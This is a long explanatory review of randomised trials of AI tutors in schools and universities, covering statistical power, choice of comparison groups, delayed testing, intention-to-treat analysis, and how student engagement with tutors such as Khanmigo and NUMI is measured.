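The Khanmigo trial illustrates these formulas. *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) lists 56 grades in its analysis plan, with about 46 observations each, or 2,576 in all. Scores within a grade correlated at 0.095, so the multiplier is 1 + 45 × 0.095, about 5.3, and the 2,576 observations carry as much information as 488 independent students. The pre-test explained 58% of the variance, which makes much smaller effects detectable. With these values, the formula gives a smallest reliably detectable effect of 0.164 SD, the same figure as in the plan.

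That is near the top of the 0.05 to 0.20 SD range for mathematics software without AI. If Khanmigo's true effect were 0.10 SD, a trial of this size would have only about a 40% chance of a significant result. According to the plan, null results for subgroups, where samples are even smaller, should not count as evidence of no effect.

### What the tutor is compared with

The measured effect of an AI tutor depends on the comparison group. Suppose students with the tutor gain 14 points. The effect is 6 points if students with no teaching gain 8, 2 points if students who use the same software without the AI gain 12, and −1 point if students with a human tutor gain 15.

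Comparing tutored students with a group that gets no teaching shows whether an hour with the tutor is better than an hour spent on something else. Northcutt and colleagues had their control group review their pre-test mistakes for about five minutes and then watch videos unrelated to the GRE. These students gained 7.8 points, so a gain measured without a control group can be misleading. No group worked through GRE problems alone, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of practice.

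Comparing software that includes an AI tutor with the same software without it isolates the tutor's effect. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built a mathematics practice site called NUMI that gave every student videos, exercises and feedback. After a mistake, half the students got help from an AI tutor and the others saw a worked solution. Effects in such trials tend to be small because the control group already has most of what makes practice useful.

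Schools deciding whether to replace a lesson with an AI tutor need a comparison with a class. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial that compared an AI tutor with a college physics class built around active learning. If the decision is whether to pay for human tutors, schools need a comparison with human tutoring. A trial can have several comparison groups, and the Eedi trial included one with pre-written hints and another with a human tutor working alone, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*.

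A control group's activity may differ from the plan. Harrison and colleagues asked control students to revise for 30 minutes a week with any resource except Medly, and teachers reported that some used other revision software. The rule also allowed general chatbots. The trial therefore measured what Medly adds to the revision tools students already have, which is useful to a school but is weak evidence about AI tutoring in general.

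### Which test to use, and when

Effects usually shrink with time, so a test on the day of the lesson tends to overstate a tutor's lasting effect. Contractor and Reyes found an effect of 0.28 SD immediately and 0.21 SD a week later. Without the second test, readers could not have known how much of the gain lasted.

Effects on researchers' own tests are often two to four times those on broad standardised tests, according to Kraft. To find out why, Gilbert and Soland analysed students' answers to individual questions from 32 trials in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (2026). Effects were 0.14 SD larger on researchers' own tests than on independently developed ones. Part of this gap arose because the teaching helped a lot on a few questions and little on others, but adjusting for this only narrowed it to 0.12 SD. In an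 earlier trial they cite, dropping one question cut the effect by 40%.

A standardised test can understate a learning gain. If a tutor spends four weeks on electrolysis and the exam has one question on it, a real improvement will hardly show in the score. It makes sense to use both a test close to the taught material and a broad one, and to say in advance which counts as the main result. Oreopoulos and Low named a nationally normed mathematics test as their primary outcome and the state exam as a co-primary one.

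A short test can fit into a lesson, like the four-question one Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues used with NUMI, but a student's score then depends heavily on luck. Luck increases the SD of the scores, and dividing the gain by a larger SD makes the effect look smaller.

### Everyone assigned, or only those who used it

Many students who have access to a tutor never open it. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to the tutor with everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they used the tutor. Developers often prefer to report results for active users, since including non-users can seem to understate the tutor's effect.

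Suppose researchers offer a tutor that has no effect to one group of students and give a control group no tutor. In each group, 20% of students are keen and would score 80, and the rest would score 50, so both groups average 56. If only the keen students use the tutor and the researchers compare them with the whole control group, the tutor appears to raise scores by 24 points.

This could explain why the estimated effect of Medly grew when Harrison and colleagues kept only students who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions. They did not treat the larger estimates as causal and kept the intention-to-treat estimate of 0.33 SD as their main result.

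Researchers can estimate the effect on users without this bias by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference between the groups in the share of students who used AI. In Contractor and Reyes's study, about 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, and almost none of the others did. The immediate effect of permission was 0.28 SD, which implies an effect of about 0.40 SD on students who used AI because they were allowed to. This calculation assumes that permission had no effect on students who did not use AI.

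For a school, the intention-to-treat figure is usually the relevant one, because a school can provide a tutor but cannot make students use it. If a tutor raised users' scores by 0.30 SD and only 15% of students used it, roughly the share that Khan Academy reports for Khanmigo, the average effect across all students offered the tutor would be 0.045 SD. Detecting that would take about 7,750 students per group, compared with 175 for an effect of 0.30 SD.

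Intention-to-treat analysis does not correct for students who never take the final test. In the Medly trial, 30.7% of students dropped out between the two tests (33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the Medly group). In the Ghana trial, 637 students took the first test and 477 took the last. If weaker students drop out of one group more than the other, the groups are no longer comparable, and no analysis of the remaining students can fully correct the difference.

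### Models change before results arrive

The most common objection to trials is that they are too slow. Harrison and colleagues distinguish evaluation lag, the wait for good evidence, from intervention drift, the changes developers make to the product in the meantime. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence among more than 800 papers collected by October 2025. Northcutt and colleagues ran their trial in summer 2026, and their September paper listed four newer models they had not tested.

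Harrison and colleagues propose short trials that teachers run in ordinary lessons and repeat as the product changes. A single trial is not very informative. With the 644 students who finished theirs and no pre-test, a trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 SD or larger. Pooling five such trials would lower that to about 0.10 SD, provided they tested roughly the same thing. Harrison and colleagues argue that this condition is plausible because models change faster than teaching methods such as practice with feedback.

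Pooling studies could also show whether newer models teach better. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated review of generative AI in mathematics education, found a pooled effect of 0.52 SD across 37 studies. The estimate had risen since the first version in January 2026, but evidence linking the effect to advances in the technology was inconclusive. So far there is little reason to discard a trial just because its model is a year old, though a tutor that failed because it made mistakes is worth retesting once they are fixed.

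Northcutt and colleagues measured only immediate gains, partly because the models would have gone out of date by the time a retention study ended.

Trials are also expensive. Northcutt and colleagues paid students $50 a session, or more than $120,000 for the 2,469 sessions they analysed, before any tutors' fees. A trial run in software a school already uses can cost much less per student. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues randomised more than 6,000 middle-school students as they logged in to NUMI during one class period, and tested them in another period about a week later. But a single lesson can produce only a small effect, which was hard to detect with their short test.

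### Withholding help from the control group

A promising tutor may not work, so students who go without it in a trial are not necessarily worse off. Some teachers object to giving such a tutor to only half of their students, but in the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, students without the unrestricted chatbot did better on the exam than those who had it.

Researchers can also design trials in which nobody goes without help. In the NUMI experiment, each student practised one of two topics, chosen at random, and the later test covered both. Students who practised fraction division served as the comparison group for those who practised percentages, and vice versa. This comparison measures the effect of the practice. Students were also randomly assigned to AI or worked solutions, so the trial could measure the effect of the AI separately.

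Researchers can also compare the AI tutor with a human tutor. They may hope to find no difference, but an ordinary significance test cannot show that there is none. A trial with ten students, for example, would rarely find a significant difference even if the AI tutor were worse.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the tutors differ by at least some margin, and checks whether the data rule it out. Researchers choose the largest difference they are willing to ignore, say 4 points, and then run two one-sided tests. One tests whether they can reject the possibility that the AI is worse by 4 points or more, and the other whether they can reject the possibility that it is better by 4 or more. Running each test at the 5% level is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −4 and 4. If the AI group gains 1 point less than the human group with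 a standard error of 1.5, the interval runs from about −3.5 to 1.5 and the tutors count as equivalent. With a standard error of 2.5, it runs from about −5.1 to 3.1 and the result is inconclusive.

The result depends on the margin researchers choose. Northcutt and colleagues used 0.25 SD of students' gains, about 4.1 points. AI and human tutoring passed for the two GRE sections combined but not for the verbal section alone. A margin of 0.25 SD is generous, because Kraft (2023) found in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* that 36% of effects in randomised education trials were below 0.05 SD. An AI tutor could therefore pass even if it were worse than a human tutor by more than the entire effect of many education programmes.

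A stricter margin requires many more students. If the tutors are equally good, a test with 80% power needs about 275 students per group for a margin of 0.25 SD and about 1,700 for 0.10 SD. Northcutt and colleagues had 140 sessions with human tutors.

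## What controlled trials of AI tutors have found

Students who study with an AI tutor usually do somewhat better on an unaided test the same day than students who study without one. Far fewer trials have tested students a week or a term later. An AI tutor that teaches better than a textbook may not teach better than a good class. In several trials, the results differed by outcome, so people can cite the same trial for opposite conclusions.

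### Tests on the day of the lesson

The simplest trials give some students a chatbot while they study and then test everyone without it. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) ran one with 334 university students in Berlin, reported in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. The students studied a few pages of an economics textbook for 25 minutes and then answered 25 multiple-choice questions, earning €0.25 for each correct answer. One group had only the pages. Another also had an AI tutor the whole time, a GPT-4 system that looked up passages in the course text. The rest read alone for ten minutes before they got the tutor.

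The researchers expected the ten-minute wait to help, because students who start by questioning a chatbot may not read the text properly. Students who had the tutor from the start finished 0.34 SD ahead of the textbook group. Those who had to wait finished 0.13 SD ahead, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so the trial gives schools no reason to impose a wait but does not show that waiting is worse. Students who had waited sent more and longer messages as soon as the tutor appeared, and the researchers suspect that this interrupted their study.

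The tutor was compared with fairly passive study. No group could take notes or highlight the text, so typing to the tutor was the only thing students could do besides read. Some of the 0.34 SD effect may come from having any way to work with the material, which note-taking might also have provided.

In Contractor and Reyes's trial, 211 undergraduates studied blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. The control group could still use Google, Wikipedia and the college library's website, while the others had an ordinary ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, with no special instructions to teach. On a five-question test straight afterwards, the students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%, an effect of 0.27 SD. Based on proctors' observations and students' own admissions, 4.9% of the control group appeared to have cheated, and the rate was 12.6 percentage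 points higher among students allowed to use AI. The researchers estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the gain.

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested an AI tutor against a much tougher comparison, active learning, in a Harvard physics course. In Kestin's classes, students first work on problems with classmates while he gives feedback, and explanations come later. According to the US public broadcaster KQED, he gave the AI tutor the same activities and the feedback notes he had prepared for the class, and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Students learned more with the tutor, and the researchers titled the 2024 version of their paper *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*. Miller told Harvard Gazette (2024) that the result was "shocking" because the course was already "very, very well taught".

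This result is hard to attribute to a weak comparison class, but it is specific to how the tutor was prepared and used. The course's own teachers prepared it for particular lessons, and an unprepared chatbot might not do as well. They recommend using it when students first encounter new material, so that class time can go to harder problems and projects. The AI was also not the only difference between the class and the tutor, since a class moves at one pace and a student alone with a tutor can set their own.

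### Tests a week later

Contractor and Reyes know of only two other studies that measured retention, and the Harvard trial is not one of them. Both found gains of 0.41 SD, one in writing cover letters after 24 hours and the other in modifying computer code after a week. In Contractor and Reyes's own study, students came back after about a week for a ten-question test, again without AI, and those who had been allowed AI were still 5.1 points ahead.

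The effect on the second test was also 0.27 SD, even though the gap in points had shrunk by a quarter, because scores on that test varied less. Measured with the first test's SD, the effect would be about 0.2. The students did not know that a second test was coming, and only 5% had looked anything up in between, so the result reflects what they remembered from one session. Cheating on the first test is very unlikely to explain it.

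The students also wrote an essay in each session. Essays written with AI available were only slightly better than the control group's (0.17 SD, not significant). A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, the students who had studied with AI wrote more clearly (0.30 SD) and kept closer to the question (0.26 SD), though the gain in overall quality was again not significant.

How students used ChatGPT seems to have mattered. Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the chat logs, and it classed 32% of users as having the AI do the work for them and 49% as working with it, mostly by asking for explanations. The essays of students who handed over the work were 0.54 SD better than the control group's in the first session and 0.02 SD better in the second. On the second knowledge test, students who worked with the AI scored 0.29 SD above the control group (p = 0.061), and those who handed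 over the work scored 0.19 SD above it (p = 0.330). Someone who graded only the first essays would have picked the wrong students as having learned most. The groups were small and students chose how to use the AI, so the comparison shows only a plausible pattern.

A chatbot that is available for weeks gives students more chances to let it do their work. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial with 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs, about half of whom got an AI support system earlier than the rest. While only they had it, their homework scores were 2.56 points higher, after adjustment for earlier homework. On a midterm that everyone took without AI, their adjusted scores were 2.47 points lower, with a 95% interval from −5.60 to 0.66. That interval includes no effect and losses of several points, but only very small gains.

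### The same software with and without AI

The NUMI experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues compared practice data with a delayed test on a much larger scale. More than 6,000 students in 20 middle schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used the site for one class period in March 2026. Half of them had its AI tutor, so the trial measured what the tutor added to the software.

The tutor offered help without waiting for students to ask. Before a problem, a student could click for help with the first step, and the tutor offered two possible steps, one based on a common misconception. After a mistake, it led the student through the solution. Half the students also worked under a "mastery" rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. The researchers thought this would make the AI more useful, since a student who only copied an answer would still have to solve the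 next question.

During practice, students under the mastery rule who had the AI tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely than those without it to get the next question right after a mistake, and they needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer. They took 2.9 minutes longer to do so, because they worked through an explanation while other students guessed again.

This measure overstates the tutor's benefit for two reasons. The next question came minutes after a walkthrough of a similar problem, and students could sometimes click for a first-step hint on it. The tutor also prevented some mistakes, so the students who still made them were a different mix from those in the group without AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues tried to correct for both effects. After the correction, they could not distinguish the tutor's 4.3-point advantage in recovering from a mistake on the first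 question from zero. For mistakes on the second question, the advantage fell from 9.4 points to 5.9 but remained significant. The explanations after mistakes probably helped, but by less than the uncorrected figures suggest.

Among students under the mastery rule, 40.2% of those with the tutor correctly answered the question matching their first practice exercise on the unaided test a week later, compared with 37.0% of those without it. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from the topic they had not practised, as one would expect if the tutor had taught something specific. Among students without the mastery rule, the AI made almost no difference to the delayed results.

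The mastery rule itself produced an even wider gap between practice and learning. Among students without AI, it raised the share who got three in a row by 28.7 percentage points but had no detectable effect on their scores a week later. They completed 4.62 more questions in the first exercise but got only 1.23 more right, so most of the extra answers were wrong. Some students presumably kept trying until they had a lucky streak. A company could not have used the increase in students reaching mastery as evidence of learning.

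Oreopoulos and colleagues call the three-point delayed gain modest, but there is a reasonable case that it matters. Among students who had neither the AI nor the mastery rule, practising a topic raised scores on the corresponding question by only 4.3 points, so the tutor added nearly as much as the practice. The site also ran slowly early in the week, which hurt the AI group more because they exchanged more messages with it, and the results looked better on days when it ran well. However, the three-point gain is the most favourable of several delayed results. The researchers reasonably focus on the first exercise, because the AI slowed students down and fewer of them reached the second, but their conclusion then depends on a single question that most students got wrong.

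### AI that helps a human tutor

When a person stands between the AI and the student, the trial measures the pair. In the Eedi trial, students who missed the first question of a unit got either a pre-written hint or a chat. The platform randomly gave each chat either to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, with a human tutor checking every draft. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports three outcomes for the 165 students:

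| Share of students who succeeded | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question on that topic after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

On the retry, students who chatted with a human tutor or LearnLM did more than 25 points better than students who got a hint. By the next unit, the advantage over the hint was 4.5 points for human tutors and 10 points for LearnLM.

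People quote the last row because LearnLM's students did 5.5 points better than the human tutors' students. The 95% credible interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, meaning that, given the data and the researchers' starting assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies in that range. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Their description of a "clear advantage" seems too strong, because the interval includes zero.

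The design may also have hidden part of any real difference between LearnLM and human tutors. A student could chat with a human in one unit and with LearnLM in the next, so lasting benefits from one would show up in the other's results. The tutors seem to have worked in both conditions too, since one said they were disappointed when a session came without AI drafts. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned something about teaching from LearnLM, such as asking students why they had chosen an answer. If they used those habits in their own chats, the human-only results would have improved and the measured difference would have shrunk.

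Human tutors edited about a quarter of the drafts in the trial, and nobody knows how the students would have done with the unedited versions. The trial therefore did not test whether AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", though Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* interprets it as suggesting that AI can.

Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that suggests three replies when a human tutor clicks a button. The tutor can use, edit or ignore them, and the AI never writes to the student. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested the tool in spring 2024 with 783 tutors at a company that provides mathematics tutoring by text chat, and 1,013 children in grades 3 to 6 at schools in the southern United States. About half the tutors, chosen at random, got the tool. At the end of a session, students could take an "exit ticket", a short check that they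 had to pass before the next lesson. Students passed in 66% of sessions when the tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. For the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. The 65% was level with the rate for the best-rated tutors who did not have the tool. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

Wang and colleagues had planned to judge the tool by a standardised mathematics test at the end of the year, but they found no significant gain on it. The trial was very unlikely to produce one, because it lasted only about seven weeks and students worked with whichever tutor was free, so the same child met tutors with and without the tool. (Stanford SCALE's summary describes the students as randomly assigned, which would have made the year-end test much more informative.) From the link between exit tickets and test scores, the researchers estimate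 that a full year with the tool might raise scores by 0.024 SD. By the standard formula, detecting an effect that small takes about 27,000 students per group, so for practical purposes the exit tickets are the only result. The value of the four-point rise in exit tickets depends on whether it carries over to anything else, which the trial did not establish.

### A five-month course with an unaided exam

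Most of these trials lasted an hour or a few weeks. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei that ended with an in-person written exam without digital devices. The exam counted towards a government-endorsed certificate that students could use in college applications, so they had a reason to try.

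Every student had the same AI tutor, which held back answers until the student had made a serious effort. The trial varied only the order of the practice problems. The control group's problems went from easy to hard within each module. For the other students, an algorithm estimated how much each student had learned, then chose the difficulty of the next problem. The algorithm relied partly on a language model's assessment of how many serious attempts the student had needed and how good their conversation with the tutor had been.

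Students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher on the exam, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. The gain was 0.215 SD for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. Because every student had an AI tutor, the trial provides evidence about how to improve one, but not about whether having one is better than having none.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems. The researchers attribute nearly all of the gain to time spent and attempts made on the platform, so the algorithm may have worked mainly by getting students to put more effort into each problem. They caution that their analysis does not establish cause. If it is right, part of the gain came from extra study time, and other methods might also have increased study time.

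The 0.15 SD effect is for students who finished the course. The researchers analysed 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating, or had a version of the programme that was not comparable. They found no significant difference in dropout between the groups, so dropout probably did not create the effect, but the result may not apply to less committed students. The students had also volunteered for the course, as The Hechinger Report points out.

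Chung and colleagues equate the gain to six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students in strong school systems gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. That rate comes from general measures of learning, while the exam tested the course's own material, so the conversion probably overstates the gain.

### How much the comparison group explains

The trials look quite different once the comparison group and the date of the test stand beside each result.

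| Trial | What the comparison group had | When the outcome was measured | Result for the AI or adaptive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics | An active-learning class | After the lesson | Learned more |
| Fischer and colleagues | Textbook pages, no notes | Same day | +0.34 SD with immediate access, +0.13 SD (not significant) with delayed access |
| Contractor and Reyes | Web search and a library site | Same day and a week later | +0.27 SD both times |
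| NUMI | Same software with worked solutions | A week later | +3 points on one question (p = 0.065) |
| Eedi | A human tutor | Next unit | +5.5 points (−1.4 to 12.4) |
| Tutor CoPilot | Human tutors without the tool | End of session and end of year | +4 points, then no significant gain |
| Chung and colleagues | Same AI tutor, fixed problem order | After five months | +0.15 SD |

A sceptic would say that AI tutors do well when the alternative is poor. The largest effect, measured in standard deviations, is over students who could only read, and the gain nearly disappears when the control group has good practice software. Similarly, Chung and colleagues found that most earlier trials of adaptive problem order used weak baselines or changed several things at once. On this view, the AI mostly gives students feedback and something to do, which schools can already provide more cheaply.

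The Harvard result does not fit this account, and neither does the finding by Northcutt and colleagues that AI and human tutoring were equivalent for the GRE as a whole. A tutor that teaches well can also show only a small gain over a strong alternative. NUMI's worked solutions also teach, so a three-point advantage over them is weak evidence of how NUMI would compare with a worksheet. Whether a comparison is too weak depends on what the students would otherwise be doing. For a student at home with a textbook and no one to ask, the textbook group is the right comparison.

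Small samples are a more serious problem than weak comparisons. Chung and colleagues examined a review of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education and found a median of about 36 students per group. A trial of that size with no pre-test can reliably detect only effects of about 0.66 SD or more, nearly twice the largest SD effect in the table. When such a trial finds a significant effect, the estimate is usually too high, because smaller estimates don't reach significance. Reviews that average many small published trials have the same problem. Contractor and Reyes used only randomised experiments, compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 of them, and found an average effect of 0.18 SD.

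That average includes both gains and losses. According to Contractor and Reyes, the losses often come from settings where the AI could do the practice for the student, as with the unrestricted GPT-4 in the Turkish trial. Gains often come from designs in which the AI coaches the student, including teacher-guided classroom practice with a chatbot (0.21 to 0.26 SD). Students in their own study gained with an unrestricted chatbot, so the tool's design cannot be the whole explanation. The task may have helped, because students had to learn a topic well enough to write about it and could not pass the test by copying an essay.

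Burns (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*, reviews four trials (Harvard, Eedi, Tutor CoPilot and one in Nigeria) and finds "substantial learning gains across all studies". That description is fair for Harvard but generous for Tutor CoPilot, whose gain was four points on an end-of-session check, and for Eedi, where the AI's lead over human tutors may be zero. Burns also notes that the AI worked alongside a human in three of the four trials, which makes those three weak evidence for tutors that students use alone.

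Fesler and colleagues found 20 studies that met their standard for causal evidence, none of which tested AI with school students in the United States. Much of the research they reviewed involved adults, took place outside the United States, or measured short-term outcomes under constrained conditions, such as a single 20-minute experiment. They conclude that students reliably do better work while they have AI, but that the effects on their later unaided work are mixed. They think tools that guide reasoning look more promising than general chatbots.

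NUMI and the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee have since begun to close the US gap. However, NUMI's students used the tutor for a single class period. A school that buys an AI tutor will want to know what students can do without it after a year, but the longest trial in the table, in Taipei, lasted about five months.

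## How engagement is measured and what it shows

Engagement is what a student does with an AI tutor, and software records much of it automatically. Schools and companies usually look at use long before anyone has test results, because a student who never opens the tutor cannot learn from it. The simplest records show who logged on and for how long. More detailed measures include how many messages a student sends, whether the student asks for help after a mistake, and how much reasoning the messages contain. These are closer to measuring learning, but they take more work and judgement to produce.

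### Log-ins and minutes

Carly Robinson and colleagues at Stanford ran two randomised trials, each in a different school district, to test whether a human helper could get young children to spend more time with an AI reading tutor (*Access is Not Enough*, 2026). According to the Overdeck Family Foundation, 355 children in grades 1 to 5 took part and were scheduled for two 30-minute sessions a week. Some children worked alone, while others had a helper who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading.

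Nearly half of the children who were supposed to work alone never used the tutor. K-12 Dive reports that average use was 2.18 minutes a week in one district and 5.23 in the other, and that a helper added 1 minute and 4.4 minutes, respectively. The tutor's maker recommends at least 30 minutes a week. Reading scores did not differ between the groups, but this does not show that the tutor fails to teach. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, Robinson says that the children never came close to using it enough to find out.

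Average minutes can also mislead readers about what went wrong. In the first district, where children used the tutor after school, a session lasted about 13 minutes, so an average of 2.18 minutes a week works out at about one session every six weeks. The main problem was that children rarely logged on, and having a helper did not make them more likely to. The researchers don't know why. Some children may have found the tutor dull, and some teachers may have given them other work that was just as useful. Log-in counts depend on what adults decide as well as on what children want.

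The children who logged on were more likely to be doing well already and less likely to be in special education. A simple comparison of users with non-users would probably have made the tutor look effective.

### The five percent problem

Low use of educational software is common and is known as the "five percent problem", from a 2024 article by Laurence Holt. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes it as a rule of thumb that a tool may work well for students who use it as directed, but only about 5% of students do. Developers' most impressive results often come from this self-selected group.

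Barshay's article describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics practice site, with 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, in the 2025–26 school year. Teachers assigned the problems, and an AI tutor helped students step by step by text, on a virtual whiteboard or aloud. Students who solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end standardised test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

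The study cannot show that Goblins caused the difference. Students who solve more problems may be more motivated and miss fewer days of school, which would raise their scores with any software. Comparing them with similar students helps only with differences the researchers had data on. Teachers were encouraged to use Goblins with struggling students, but some assigned it to whole classes and others skipped it. If teachers gave more problems to students who were falling behind, the comparison could understate the effect. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial.

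The Goblins data also show how much a usage figure depends on the threshold. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, far more than the five percent problem would suggest, but only 6% used the site for at least half an hour a week, the more usual recommendation.

### Messages, and help after a mistake

The two-year Khanmigo trial by Oreopoulos and Low avoided much of the access problem by adding the tutor to daily remedial sessions that students already had to attend, in small groups led by a teacher or specialist. Students in the grades assigned to the programme averaged about 30 minutes of practice a week on Khan Academy, where Khanmigo was one click away. That was well below the scheduled time, because schools cancelled or shortened many sessions, but far more than students usually do when software is optional.

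Assignment to the programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 SD per school year across both years, an effect significant only at the 10% level. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second. The difference between the years could easily be due to chance.

In these averages, Oreopoulos and Low included students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions, because excluding them would have removed many of the students who had gained most. To estimate the effect of a full year in the programme, they divided the second-year effect by about 0.6, the share of the year that assigned students spent in it, and got 0.14 SD. This calculation assumes that students kept no benefit from the sessions after leaving. If they kept some, 0.14 SD is too high.

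Khanmigo probably contributed little to the gain. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD, which is close to what an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found: 0.005 SD per hour on average, and about 0.009 SD in classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Students in the programme who mastered more skills per week had higher scores, but the number of chats with Khanmigo was unrelated to scores once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. This comparison is only suggestive because neither skills nor chats were randomised, but records of how students used the tutor also support the conclusion that Khanmigo contributed little.

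For 563 students in the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched every message to Khanmigo with the exercise the student was working on. The results run from crude to fine:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Students who sent Khanmigo at least one message | 96% |
| Practice days on which the median student sent a message | 33% |
| Exercise sessions in which the median student sent a message | 14% |
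| Exercise sessions containing a mistake in which the median student sent a message | 17% |
| Messages with a mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |

Although a company could truthfully report that 96% of these students used its AI tutor, the fourth row is more useful, because a tutor should have the most to offer after a mistake. The median student wrote to Khanmigo after 17% of mistakes, barely above the 14% for all exercise sessions, so making a mistake did little to prompt students to use the tutor. Students who didn't write to it weren't always missing help they needed, since some would have spotted the slip themselves or asked the teacher in the room.

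In late January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default soon after the page loaded. There was no detectable change in how often students sent messages, whether or not they had made a mistake, so the extra click to open the chat was not the main obstacle to using it.

### The reasoning in a message

Two students can each send ten messages and do very different amounts of thinking. In 2014, the education researchers Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie proposed a scale of how students engage with material, called ICAP after its four levels. A *passive* student only receives information, for example by reading an explanation. An *active* student does something with the material without adding to it, such as copying a step or picking out a number. A *constructive* student produces something that was not in the material, such as a reason, a comparison or a prediction. In *interactive*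 learning, two partners build on each other's constructive contributions. Chi and Wylie predict that students learn more at each level, from passive up to interactive.

Oreopoulos and Low give paraphrased examples of what students sent to Khanmigo. They did not use ICAP, but the messages are easy to score:

| Student's message | What came before | Level |
|---|---|---|
| "whats the answer" | Khanmigo asked which number a clock's short hand pointed to | Passive: the student wants to be given the result |
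| A click on a prompt asking for help checking an answer | The student had worked on a problem | Passive: the student leaves the checking to the tutor |
| "6 x 8" | Khanmigo asked how the student got 48 | Active: the student reports a step but gives no reason for it |
| "what is perpendicular?" | The student was working on a geometry problem | Active: the student asks for a definition and offers no idea |
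| An explanation that the answer had to be 60 degrees because every other option was over 90 | Khanmigo asked how the student worked it out | Constructive: the student supplies the reasoning |

The interactive level describes an exchange, so no single message can be interactive. Suppose a student who added 1/4 and 2/3 to get 3/7 notices that 3/7 is smaller than 2/3 and wonders whether adding the denominators was wrong. The tutor asks how the student could make the pieces the same size, and the student suggests twelfths. This exchange is interactive because each builds on what the other said.

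Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages into five categories that roughly match the scale. Clicks on suggested prompts (24.2%) and low-effort messages such as "idk" (12.6%) are mostly passive. Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions (39.4%) are active. Off-task messages, including requests for jokes and essays, made up 9.3%. The remaining 14.5% contained a question or some reasoning, but some of these, like the question about "perpendicular", are only active, so the constructive share is probably below 14.5%.

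ICAP scores what students visibly do, which can differ from what they think. A student who types "60" may have reasoned carefully and seen no need to explain, and a polished explanation may have come from another chatbot. Oreopoulos and Low also point out that a tutor that asks short questions gets short answers, so some of the 39.4% may be students doing what Khanmigo asked.

### Khan Academy's reading and its own metric

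Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, accepts that students used the tutor infrequently, but in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* he argues that 0.14 SD is the number to focus on and that the smaller figures understate the programme's effect. He stresses that 14 of the 18 schools used other educational software in their control groups, so the programme was compared with more than worksheets. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to the smaller figures.

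His account of the 0.14 SD is less accurate. He says the researchers isolated the students who stayed for the whole second year, but they avoided that comparison because it would be biased and rescaled the average effect instead. The 0.14 SD is the estimated effect on a student who spends a full year in the sessions. The 0.08 SD is the average effect on everyone the schools placed in the sessions during the second year, an intention-to-treat figure of the kind a district usually needs.

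Khan Academy has since redesigned its classroom product so that Khanmigo joins students' practice without waiting for them to open it. Khan says all its school district partners will have the new version this school year. The redesign responds to the trial's finding, but it also makes the old measures less informative, because a tutor that starts conversations will probably get more replies whether or not students are thinking harder.

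Khan Academy's own metrics include how long students wait for a reply, whether they solve the next problem alone, and "cognitive engagement quality". For this last metric, an automated rater grades each exchange as passive, active or constructive, and an exchange counts if it is at least active. These grades are close to the ICAP framework without its top level, interactive. If the rater follows Chi and Wylie's definitions, the bar is fairly low, since a student can be active without contributing an idea.

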